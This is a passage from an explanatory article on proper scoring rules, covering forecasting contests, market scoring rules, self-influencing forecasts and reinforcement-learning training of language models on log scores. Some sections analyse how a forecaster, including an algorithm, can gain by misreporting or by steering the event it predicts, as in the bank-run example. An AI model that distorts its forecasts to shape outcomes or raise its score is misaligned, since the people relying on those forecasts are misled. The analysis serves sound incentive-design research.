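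Even if a platform uses a proper score for each question, the way it combines the scores can reward dishonest forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five questions, about 30 ordinary players and one perfect forecaster. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% with one distorted forecast and 17.3% with two. These distortions were the best of many they tried, so the gains are probably slightly overstated. After about ten questions, the gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller.

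A title can also act as a prize. Good Judgment Open recruited "superforecasters" from the top 2% of its users. The site's improper scoring rule added a further distortion. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, a forecaster who believed the probability was 10% did best by entering 74%. The company told them that it already knew about the flaw and that its superforecasters used a separate site with a proper score.

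Forecasters who can choose their questions may avoid the hard ones. Suppose a leaderboard ranks people by average Brier score, and someone has an average of 0.16. Any question with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 would be expected to worsen their average, even if they knew the probability exactly, so they do better by skipping it. The same range applies to someone with an average log score of −0.5. Adding up scores instead of averaging them can encourage forecasters to answer more questions, even when they have nothing to add. Under Metaculus's old points system, Sempere and Lawsen thought that someone who copied the community's median forecast on every question could reach the top 100 within months.

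In late 2023 Metaculus began replacing its old scores with the Baseline and Peer scores, and introduced two accuracy leaderboards. One adds up Baseline scores, which favours people who answer many questions. The other averages Peer scores, which favours people who research a few questions well. But someone averaging +20 still has a reason to skip a question on which they expect to score only +10. Many tournament questions also hide the community's forecast at first so that nobody can copy it.

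Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, with zero for any question they skip. Entrants with positive totals share the prize money in proportion to the squares of their totals. Metaculus says this is essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, and it gives less weight to closely related questions.

Squaring the total distorts forecasts in a small tournament. An extra point is worth more when the total is already high, so forecasters care more about their score in the outcome where they beat the crowd. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, everyone else has reported 0.5, and the forecaster expects 500 points from the other questions. If the other entrants' totals stay fixed, the best report is about 0.744. With 5,000 points from the other questions, it is 0.704. Metaculus's claim therefore holds for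 forecasters with a large total. Those near the minimum prize, now $50, have another reason to gamble.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson found a way to reward many forecasters without the cost growing with their number. According to Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, he introduced the logarithmic market scoring rule in 2003, and several companies later adopted it for prediction markets. The sponsor posts a starting probability for each outcome, and any trader can replace the current probabilities with new ones. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives

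b × ln(new probability / previous probability),

using the probabilities for the outcome that occurred. The sponsor chooses b, the number of dollars per nat. A trader whose forecast is worse than the previous one owes money.

This payment is the trader's log score minus the previous trader's, multiplied by b. The previous forecast is already fixed, so a trader who moves only once does best by reporting what they believe. Their expected profit is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from their belief to the previous forecast.

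Suppose b is $100 and the forecast probability that the project finishes on time starts at 0.5. Ana moves it to 0.7, Ben to 0.6 and Chloe to 0.85, and all three are honest.

| Trader | Move | Payment if on time | Payment if late | Expected payment at own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 to 0.7 | $33.65 | −$51.08 | $8.23 |
| Ben | 0.7 to 0.6 | −$15.42 | $28.77 | $2.26 |
| Chloe | 0.6 to 0.85 | $34.83 | −$98.08 | $14.89 |
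| Total | 0.5 to 0.85 | $53.06 | −$120.40 | |

When the three logarithms are added, every forecast between the first and last cancels out, so the total is b × ln(final probability / starting probability). The final probability can't be more than 1, so the sponsor pays at most b × ln(1/starting probability). If the market starts with equal probabilities on n outcomes, the most the sponsor can lose is b × ln n, however many people trade. Here that is 100 × ln 2 = $69.31. If the project is late, the sponsor collects $120.40, so a real-money market needs deposits. Chloe would have to deposit $98.08.

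Play-money markets need no deposits, but they often give prizes to the traders with the highest balances, which brings back the problem of the top-score contest. Witkowski and colleagues point out that awarding a single prize by lottery, with each trader's chance of winning proportional to their balance, would give traders a reason to maximise their expected balance instead.

### Traders who can move again

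A trader who will have another chance to trade may do better by not trading at first. Suppose the project will finish on time only if a permit and a delivery both arrive, each with an independent 0.5 chance. The market starts at 0.25. Alice knows that the permit will arrive, and Bob knows whether the delivery will.

If Alice trades honestly first, she moves the market to 0.5 and expects to earn $14.38. Bob works out what she knows, adds what he knows, and moves the market to 0 or 1, so she can't earn anything more. If she lets Bob go first, he moves the market to 0.5 or 0. If he moves it to 0.5, she moves it to 1 and earns $69.31. If he moves it to 0, she earns nothing, so she earns $34.66 on average by waiting. She would also gain by waiting if she knew that the permit would not arrive, so Bob learns nothing from her waiting.

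Alice could also try to mislead others. Suppose the market is at 0.5, and she believes 0.7 but enters 0.3. If nobody reacts, she can move it to 0.7 later and end up with the same total as if she had been honest. But if a follower takes her move as evidence against the event and lowers the forecast to 0.2 before she moves it to 0.7, her expected profit rises from $8.23 to $32.60. The extra $24.38, after rounding, is the follower's expected loss if Alice's belief is right. Sensible traders would learn to distrust early moves, which would make honest ones less useful too.

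Ban and colleagues summarise two papers on when this happens, by Chen and colleagues (2010) and by Chen and Waggoner (2016). If the traders' pieces of information are perfect substitutes, they trade honestly and as early as they can. In the extreme case, two people have read the same accounts, and whoever trades first collects the whole reward. If the pieces of information are perfect complements, like the permit and the delivery, the traders are still honest but trade as late as they can. Between perfect substitutes and perfect complements, traders may misstate what they know.

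Both papers assume that each trader starts with one fixed piece of information. Ban and colleagues instead study an expert who keeps receiving new information about a quantity such as a future price. The market learns over time, but the expert always knows more. The expert does best by telling the truth and updating the forecast whenever new information arrives. This result requires that everyone knows how good the expert is and that earlier information gives no clue to what will arrive next. In another of their examples, the expert does better by hiding the first signal, because revealing it might let the market work out the exact answer from the next public announcement.

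An organisation can remove the incentive to wait for others by asking all forecasters to submit individual sealed reports at the same time and paying each forecaster according to their own log score. The organisation then has to combine the reports itself, and each forecaster works without seeing what the others know.

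## Forecasts that change what they predict

Sealed reports stop forecasters from influencing one another, but an organisation that publishes or acts on a forecast may change the event itself. Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative. McCarthy's 1956 paper assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person asking could influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) drop that assumption in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases can lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. Other forecasts make their outcomes more likely. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) gives the example of inflation, where people who expect high prices buy early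 and push prices up.

### A forecast that helps itself come true

Suppose the organisation sends the forecast to its suppliers, who give priority to projects that look likely to finish on time. If the forecaster reports q, the probability of an on-time finish becomes

f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q.

A report of 0.4 makes the probability 0.5, and a report of 0.8 makes it 0.7. Only a report of 0.6 matches the probability it produces. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a report a fixed point. They treat a report as honest if it is a fixed point, because it then equals what the forecaster believes after making it.

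The forecaster's expected log score is now f(q) ln q + (1 − f(q)) ln(1 − q).

| Report q | Resulting probability | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.673 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.653 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | −0.638 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.655 |

A report of about 0.82 maximizes the forecaster's expected score, although the project then has only about a 0.71 chance of finishing on time. The overstatement lowers the expected score by 0.036 nats. But an event with a probability of 0.71 is easier to forecast than one with a probability of 0.6, which raises the expected score by 0.071 nats, for a net gain of 0.035 nats. Here the log score rewards the forecaster for making the outcome more certain, and for exaggerating to do so.

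The slope of the expected score shows why this is hard to avoid:

f′(q) ln(q/(1 − q)) + (f(q) − q)/(q(1 − q)).

The second term is the slope from the original proof, with f(q) in place of p, and it is zero at a fixed point. The first term is the gain from influencing the outcome. It is zero only if the report is one half or a small change in the report has no effect on the event. At any other fixed point between 0 and 1, the forecaster can gain by changing the report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for smooth, strictly proper scores, if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the range.

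Steering can also lead a forecaster to understate the probability. Suppose the manager adds staff when the forecast is low, so that f(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q. The fixed point is again 0.6, but the report with the highest expected score is about 0.575, which raises the true probability to 0.612.

When there are several fixed points, the score also influences which outcome the forecaster brings about. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper forecasting whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers withdrawing their money if a run looks likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once published. But the newspaper gets its best expected log score by forecasting about 97%, which makes the probability of a run about 94%. If it forecast 10% instead, the bank would probably survive.

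### How large the error can be

Setting the slope to zero gives the gap between the best report and the true probability:

q − f(q) = f′(q) × q(1 − q) ln(q/(1 − q)).

The factor multiplying f′(q) always lies between −0.224 and 0.224, so with two outcomes the error under the log score is at most 0.224 times the steepest slope of f. The supplier example has a slope of 0.5 and an error of 0.112, which is about the largest error possible with that slope. If changing the report by ten percentage points moves the true probability by no more than one, the error is at most about two points, which many organisations could ignore.

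Oesterheld and colleagues prove a limit on how far the best report can be from the true probabilities, for smooth proper scores with any number of outcomes. The limit depends on how strongly the report influences the event and on the shape of the convex curve G that defines the score. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the limit is half the slope of f, more than twice the limit for the log score. In the supplier example, the best report under the Brier score is 1, which makes the true probability 0.8.

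Another score could do better than either. For any proper score with two outcomes, the error is f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q), so it helps to choose a curve G whose slope G′ is small compared with its curvature G″ everywhere. If G′(q) = exp(Kq), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use such curves to prove that the organisation can make the error as small as it likes if it knows a limit on the forecaster's influence.

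The exponential score's guarantee comes with a very uneven incentive for accuracy. To keep the error below 0.01 when the slope of f may be as high as 0.5, K has to be 50. A small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,200 times as much near two-thirds as near one half. An organisation can't sensibly offer a forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy at some probabilities and a few cents at others, and an AI system trained this way might forecast badly wherever the incentive was weak. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this guarantee has the same defect. The exponential score also makes the forecaster always prefer the highest fixed point or always prefer the lowest, depending on which way the curve slopes.

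With three or more outcomes, even this remedy is unavailable, because no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every f that keeps the forecaster's influence within a given limit. When the influence is small, the smallest error any score can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to it.

To gauge the typical size of these errors, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear responses to forecasts of five outcomes and found the best report under the Brier score for 948 of them. The distance between the report and the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These are toy models, and real responses may be much weaker or stronger, but the results suggest that large errors don't require carefully chosen examples.

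Fixed points do arise if the forecaster treats the effect of the published forecast as given. Suppose the organisation publishes 0.5 for one project, finds that similar projects finish on time 55% of the time, publishes 0.55 for the next, and so on. The forecasts run 0.5, 0.55, 0.575, 0.5875 and approach 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods work this way. They also show that a prediction market ends up near a fixed point if each trader has little weight, because no single trader then gains much by steering the outcome.

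### Audits

Chan asks whether the threat of an audit could keep forecasters honest. In Chan's model, the expected penalty grows with the distance between the reported probability and the event's probability before any forecast. The supplier example fits one version of the model, in which the original probability is 0.6 and a forecast moves the true probability halfway from there to the reported value.

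If the expected penalty is (q − 0.6)² nats, the best report under the log score falls from 0.82 to 0.69. A penalty ten times as large lowers it to 0.61. No finite multiple of this penalty lowers it to 0.6, because the penalty has zero slope there, while the gain from steering has a nonzero slope. Chan proves that the same is true for every strictly proper score unless the original probability is 0, one half or 1.

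The solution is to replace the reward for accuracy with a fixed salary. A forecaster who receives this salary, less the expected audit penalty, does best by reporting the original probability. But the audit must detect how far the report is from that probability, and an organisation that could do this reliably would have little need for the forecaster. Chan acknowledges assuming this knowledge in the model, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

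It is also unclear what the forecaster should report. In Chan's second version, extreme forecasts pull the probability towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the original probability is 0.9, a report of 0.9 lowers it to 0.644. Chan counts 0.9 as the honest report, but anyone who relied on it would be badly misled. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, the forecaster would instead report the fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability that results from publishing it.

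### Forecasts with a condition

Some events have no fixed point. Suppose the manager hires an extra crew only if the forecast of an on-time finish is below 0.5. The probability of finishing on time is 0.9 with the crew and 0.3 without it. Any forecast below 0.5 makes the probability 0.9, and any other forecast makes it 0.3, so no forecast can be right. A fixed point is guaranteed only if the response to the forecast is continuous, without a jump like this one.

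Boeken and colleagues propose asking for two forecasts, one for if the manager hires the crew and one for if the manager doesn't. The forecaster can report a 0.9 chance of finishing on time with the crew and 0.3 without it, and both numbers stay correct whatever the manager does. The organisation must observe both whether the manager hired the crew and whether the project finished on time. It then scores only the forecast for the decision the manager made.

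This works if the forecast affects the project only through the crew, and nothing else affects both the hiring decision and the finishing date. If the builders also read the forecast and work harder, the conditional probabilities still depend on the reported forecast. If a storm warning prompts the manager to hire the crew and the storm then delays the project, the forecast no longer shows what the crew itself would achieve. Boeken and colleagues prove that, for an organisation that knows only which factors influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition separates the forecast from the outcome in this way.

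However, even when a correct forecast exists, the log score may not reward it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a highway where traffic jams are hard to predict. A forecaster can announce a terrible jam on the highway, which sends everyone to another road where traffic is easy to predict. The forecaster scores well on the second road and is never penalized for the false forecast about the first.

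A broader impossibility result applies to ordinary proper scores generally when the organisation knows nothing about how people will respond to the forecast. Under the log score, for example, a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable event can score better than an honest forecast of an unpredictable one. If accurate forecasts lead to the unpredictable situation and inaccurate ones to the predictable one, the forecaster gains by being wrong even about the condition that comes true.

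One remedy is to remove the reward for predictability. The expected log or Brier loss is the sum of the event's own unpredictability and the error in the forecast, and Boeken and colleagues suggest penalizing the forecaster only for the error. In the supplier example, the squared error is zero at a report of 0.6 and 0.0121 at 0.82, so the forecaster does best at 0.6. But estimating this error without bias requires at least two outcomes for each condition under the same forecast. That is possible for a forecast that covers many similar projects, but not for one warehouse. Their formulas cover the Brier score and a score used with continuous quantities, but not the log score.

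### Forecasts used to choose between actions

The problem is especially serious when the organisation uses forecasts to make a choice. Suppose it will hire whichever of two contractors is forecast to be more likely to finish on time. The forecaster believes the probability is 0.6 for Ash and 0.1 for Birch. Reporting those numbers honestly gets Ash hired and gives an expected log score of −0.673. Reporting 0.05 for Ash and 0.1 for Birch gets Birch hired and raises the expected score to −0.325. The false forecast for Ash is never scored, because Ash doesn't do the job and there is no outcome to compare it with.

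If the log score pays $1,000 per nat, the forecaster gains $348 on average by persuading the organisation to hire a contractor who will almost certainly be late. Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem in 2010. Robin Hanson had proposed decision markets in 1999. These have one prediction market for each possible action, and all trades in the markets for actions not taken are void.

Paying traders only for improving on the previous forecast does not solve the problem. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. The market forecast is a 60% chance that A finishes on time and an 80% chance that B does, while a trader believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. An honest trader earns nothing, because the manager hires B and the forecast for B was already correct. If the trader instead pushes the forecast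 for B below 70%, the manager hires A and the trader earns a reward for correcting A's forecast. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule at $100 per nat, that reward averages $2.16, but the manager's chance of an on-time finish falls from 80% to 70%.

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the score by that chance. Suppose the organisation hires the contractor with the better forecast with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. It multiplies the log score by 1/0.95 if it hires the first and by 20 if it hires the second. Each contractor's forecast then contributes

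(chance of hiring) × (expected log score) / (chance of hiring) = expected log score.

The chances cancel out in the expected reward, as they do when an organisation replicates one finding in ten and pays ten times the rate. Forecasters therefore gain nothing by steering the choice, and honesty is again their best strategy.

Getting honest forecasts this way has two drawbacks for the organisation. It sometimes hires the contractor it expects to be worse, which here lowers the chance of an on-time finish from 60% to 57.5%. Its payments also vary much more. With reports limited to between 0.001 and 0.999 and a rate of $100 per nat, the base needed to keep a forecaster out of debt rises from $691 to about $13,800. Cutting the chance of a random choice from 5% to 1% raises it to about $69,000. Chen and colleagues prove that a strictly proper decision market must randomise, and that its worst-case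 loss grows without limit as the chance of any action approaches zero. The forecaster must also believe that the organisation would hire Birch if the draw selected it.

An organisation that only wants to know whom to hire can ask one expert for a recommendation and pay them a share of the benefit. Suppose the expert gets a $1,000 bonus if the person hired finishes on time, and thinks Ash has a 60% chance of doing so and Birch a 10% chance. The expert then expects $600 from recommending Ash and $100 from recommending Birch. The organisation can follow the advice every time. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) develops this method for a single expert and leaves open how to divide the credit among several.

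Boeken and colleagues show that the organisation can also get an honest forecast for the contractor it hires by adding a small scoring payment. The payment must be too small to make recommending the worse contractor worthwhile. If the contractors' chances differ by at least 0.1, recommending the worse one costs the expert at least $100 in expected bonus, so the organisation can safely add a clipped log score at up to about $14 per nat. The forecast for the rejected contractor remains unreliable because nothing rewards its accuracy.

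### Keeping the forecast away from the event

The simplest protection is to keep the report private until the question resolves. This works for the organisation in the original example, which wants to know how much insurance to buy, as long as buying it doesn't change how hard anyone works. It doesn't work if the manager reads the report and hires a crew, because the few people who see a private report can still influence the event.

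If the forecast has to be public, the organisation can ask about something the forecast can't affect. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who limited themselves to short periods, over which new public health measures would have little effect on the figures. For a choice between contractors, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests forecasting observable proxies for the consequences of each action. For example, if both contractors have other jobs due in May, the organisation can ask about those jobs, score both forecasts whoever it hires, and always choose the contractor with the more favourable forecast. This method is useful only to the extent that results on the May jobs indicate how each contractor would perform on the organisation's own project.

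*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists four known ways to handle forecasts that guide decisions: using proxies, randomising, compensating experts for what they lose when the organisation chooses an action they dislike, and having forecasters compete for a fixed total, so that one's gain is another's loss. When two forecasters compete this way, an easily predicted action raises both their scores and leaves the difference unchanged. This reasoning depends on the competitors knowing much the same things. The trader in the developer example was also paid relative to an earlier forecast, but she still gained by lying because she knew something about A that the market didn't.

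Conditional forecasts are most useful when an organisation needs to know the effect of its own decision. The organisation should name every decision the forecast might influence, record which one it takes, and make sure the forecaster doesn't profit from the choice. If it can't randomise the decision, it can have one expert recommend a decision for a share of the benefit, then ask a second expert for a forecast once the decision is final. The second expert can no longer influence the decision, so the ordinary log score again rewards honesty as long as the new forecast stays private.

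## Training language models on log scores of resolved questions

Paying a language model would not change its forecasts, so rewarding it means changing the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a formula scores them, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training on log scores requires many questions with known outcomes. The quickest way to get them is to ask about events that have already resolved, while showing the model only what people knew beforehand. The model also can't influence an event that is already over.

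### The training loop

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, in this way. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Freeze a collection of English-language news at some past date.
2. Write a yes-or-no question about an event due to resolve after that date, using only the frozen news.
3. Have a separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, settle the outcome from later news. It never sees the forecasts, and the researchers discard any question it can't settle with high confidence.
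4. Give the frozen news and the question to the model in training, which reasons and states a probability. Repeat this to get four independent forecasts.
5. Give each forecast its log score, with probabilities limited to between 0.001 and 0.999.
6. Subtract the group's average score from each forecast's score. Adjust the model so that the reasoning and forecasts with above-average scores become more likely, and the others less likely.

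Suppose the four forecasts for the warehouse are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and 70% of projects that look like this one finish on time. The table shows each forecast's score relative to the group's average.

| Forecast | If on time | If late | Average over many such projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.277 | +0.586 | −0.018 |
| 0.6 | −0.094 | +0.363 | +0.043 |
| 0.7 | +0.060 | +0.075 | +0.064 |
| 0.9 | +0.311 | −1.024 | −0.089 |

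Training on a single on-time finish makes the model more likely to forecast 0.9, and training on a single late finish makes it more likely to forecast 0.5. The combined adjustments favour 0.7 only over many similar questions. Subtracting the average score removes much of the effect of luck, because all four forecasts are scored against the same outcome, and it doesn't change the direction of the expected adjustment.

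The program also needs a score for answers that contain no readable probability. If that score were −0.5, writing nonsense would score better than honestly reporting 0.6, which has an expected score of −0.673. In a later comparison of reward formulas, some of the same researchers gave unreadable answers −8, which is below −6.9, the lowest possible score for a readable answer.

### Results on Metaculus questions

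In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on later dates, using 500 questions made by the same process and 293 that people wrote for Metaculus. The table gives the Metaculus results. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across ten bins of similar forecasts.

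| Model | Log score | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | −0.721 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | −0.700 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger untrained model | −0.683 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | −0.574 | 0.179 | 0.104 |

On the 500 generated questions, training raised the log score from −0.717 to −0.598 and cut the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.060.

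The untrained model was a weak baseline, since its log score was worse than the −0.693 from answering 0.5 to every question. The paper also doesn't report the share of Metaculus questions that resolved as yes. If it was 26%, answering 0.26 every time would have scored −0.573, about the same as the trained model. The trained model's Brier score would still have been better than that constant forecast's 0.192, so the model probably learned something about individual events. Comparing its scores with those from always forecasting the actual rate of yes would show how much.

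The discarded questions may also have affected the results. News outlets report events more often than non-events, so it may have been harder for the resolving model to confirm that something had not happened. If the researchers discarded 20% of the questions whose answer was no, and none whose answer was yes, then events with a true probability of 0.5 would resolve as yes in 55.6% of the remaining questions, and training would reward a forecast of 0.556.

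All four authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result because they generated the questions with the company's data platform and the paper links to it. They have published the trained model and the data, so other researchers can check the findings.

### Leakage of later information

A test on past events measures forecasting only if the model has no access to what happened next. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In feature leakage, the material given to the model contains later information, such as a web page updated after the event. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome from its training text.

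Leakage can easily account for a gain of the size reported in *Future-as-Label*. Suppose a model's honest forecasts average −0.611, but it remembers the answers to a fifth of the questions and scores almost 0 on those. Its average rises to −0.489, an apparent improvement of 0.122 nats. In training, leakage rewards the model for searching its memory, which won't help it answer a question about a warehouse due next June. Leakage may also teach the model to rely on vague recollections, and so make it overconfident about future events.

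In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe problems with early research on forecasting with language models. In 2024 several groups reported that language models forecast nearly as well as superforecasters. Critics then found that some tests used events that happened before the model's training data ended, some searches returned articles from after the outcome, and some samples were too small to support the conclusions.

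*Future-as-Label* only partly protects against leakage. It excludes news articles with missing or ambiguous dates, which reduces feature leakage. It also states that every training event resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, but doesn't give the cutoff date. Qwen3's developers published their technical report in May 2025, months after the last training question's forecast date, so these dates alone can't rule out parametric leakage.

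AlphaBet, the system Ye and colleagues built, has better protection against parametric leakage. Its starting model, GLM-4.5-Air, became public on 28 July 2025, before the training forecasts start on 1 August 2025. The test events closed between March and May 2026. The model searches for its own evidence in a news archive that returns only articles dated on or before the forecast date. The archive holds saved copies, so the articles don't include later edits to the web pages. The researchers also removed questions for which the evidence revealed the answer.

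AlphaBet's instructions tell the model never to rely on memories of how the event turned out. A model that remembered the outcome but reported 0.6 because of this instruction would be giving a probability it didn't believe, and the log score would penalise it for that. Using events that postdate the model is therefore a better safeguard than asking the model to ignore what it knows.

### How dividing by the spread undoes the reward

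*Future-as-Label* trains with a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers developed for tasks such as mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. After subtracting the group's average score, standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step this version omits. The division gives every group a similar influence on the model, but it can change the best report, because the standard deviation depends on the outcome and only multiplying by the same positive number for every outcome is sure to leave the best report unchanged.

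In the warehouse example, the four scores have a standard deviation of 0.216 if the project finishes on time and 0.618 if it is late. Dividing by the standard deviation almost triples the weight of an on-time finish relative to a late one.

| Forecast | Average relative score | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.018 | −0.61 |
| 0.6 | +0.043 | −0.13 |
| 0.7 | +0.064 | +0.23 |
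| 0.9 | −0.089 | +0.51 |

Training now favours 0.9, which the undivided scores rated the worst of the four.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive the general effect. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the average and standard deviation of the model's possible scores if the answer is yes, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities if it is no. Without division, a forecast q has an expected relative score proportional to

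p(ln q − μ₁) + (1 − p)(ln(1 − q) − μ₀).

This has its maximum at q = p, because μ₁ and μ₀ don't depend on the individual forecast. With division, and with large groups, it becomes approximately

(p/σ₁)(ln q − μ₁) + ((1 − p)/σ₀)(ln(1 − q) − μ₀).

Unequal weights multiply the odds of the best report, as payments that arrive sooner after a yes do, but here the factor is σ₀/σ₁. In the example, this raises the odds from 2.33 to 6.69 and the best report from 0.7 to 0.87.

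The distortion also feeds on itself. Suppose the model's forecasts cluster closely around some value q. A small change in the forecast changes the score by 1/q per unit if the answer is yes and by 1/(1 − q) if it is no, so σ₀/σ₁ is about q/(1 − q). The odds that training aims for are therefore

[p/(1 − p)] × [q/(1 − q)].

If the true probability p is 0.7 and the model's forecasts are near 0.7, the training target is 0.845. Once the forecasts are near 0.845, the target becomes 0.927, and then 0.967. When p is above one half, the target is always higher than the current forecast, so the forecasts rise until they reach the highest value the rules allow. When p is below one half, they fall to the lowest value allowed.

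Changing to another proper score doesn't help, because the slopes after a yes and after a no have the same ratio, q/(1 − q), for any smooth proper score. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they simulated the Brier score, and suspected that it would affect strictly proper scores in general.

### Tests with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories, each category with a known probability of a yes. In place of a language model, they trained a table of adjustable numbers that set a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. Standard GRPO pushed every forecast to 0.01 or 0.99, with a calibration error of 0.239. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the error was 0.002.

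They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of lab experiments in which biologists reduced a gene's activity and measured the effect on cells. The model's calibration error was 0.292 when training included division by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. Models trained with PPO and RLOO, two other common methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, had errors of 0.038 and 0.040.

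Checking only whether the forecasts fell on the correct side of 50% would have missed the problem. By that measure, the gene model was right 67% of the time with the division and 68% without it. On the invented data, both versions were right 75% of the time.

The comparison on gene experiments probably exaggerates the harm standard GRPO would do in practice, because an engineer watching the validation score would have stopped training sooner than Bereket and Leskovec did. They tested the other models at the point in training where those models did best on separate validation data. They tested the standard GRPO model at the same late point, although its validation score had started falling early on, to see where it would end up.

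With three or more outcomes, Ye and colleagues prove that the division moves the target for each outcome in proportion to

(probability of the outcome) / (standard deviation of the scores when it occurs).

The full formula also adds a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. The target is correct only if all the standard deviations are equal. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the standard deviations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the target is 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06, which is too confident. If they are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the target is 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15, which is too cautious. Unequal standard deviations can also shift probability between outcomes without making the forecast clearly sharper or flatter.

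In practice, the result was overconfidence. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division and tested both versions on 797 combinations of event and date. Each Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over all outcomes.

| Reward in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The model's Brier score on the same test was 0.731 before training, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Its success at picking the most likely outcome hardly changed. In the Brier-reward run, the model trained with the division also gave 121 invalid answers out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the model trained without it, which accounts for some of the gap. But the gap remained statistically significant under both rewards when the researchers compared only the questions that both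 models had answered validly.

The remedy is to remove the division, as *Future-as-Label* and AlphaBet both do. Many training programs also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which makes it trade accuracy for similarity to an untrained forecaster. A very small penalty seems tolerable, since the well-calibrated gene models were trained with one.

### Five proper rewards compared

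Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, asked whether it matters which proper score a model trains on. They trained five versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the reward, and tested each on 965 others. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, and the other two are the statistician Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock.

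Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they used two from the beta family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale to penalise mistakes most. Beta(2,8) does so around 0.125, and Beta(8,8) around 0.5. "Ranking" in the table is the chance that an event that happened was given a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward in training | Log score | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Ranking |
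|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The log-trained model had the best log score and calibration, and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and ranking. Each row comes from a single training run, however, and this pattern is not robust. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the two rewards tied on ranking. The Brier-trained models had Brier scores from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a far wider spread than the gap of 0.0005 in the table.

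The models' ranking also depends on how many forecasts are used per question and how they are combined. The table shows the average score of five separate forecasts per question. When the researchers scored the median of the five forecasts, the Brier-trained model had the best log score. When they used one forecast per question, the Beta(2,8) model had the best log score, Brier score and calibration.

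The poor performance of Beta(8,8) is easier to explain. That score penalizes a small mistake about 110,000 times as much at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.05. Only 27% of the training questions resolved as yes, so many of them probably called for low forecasts, where the reward barely penalized small mistakes.

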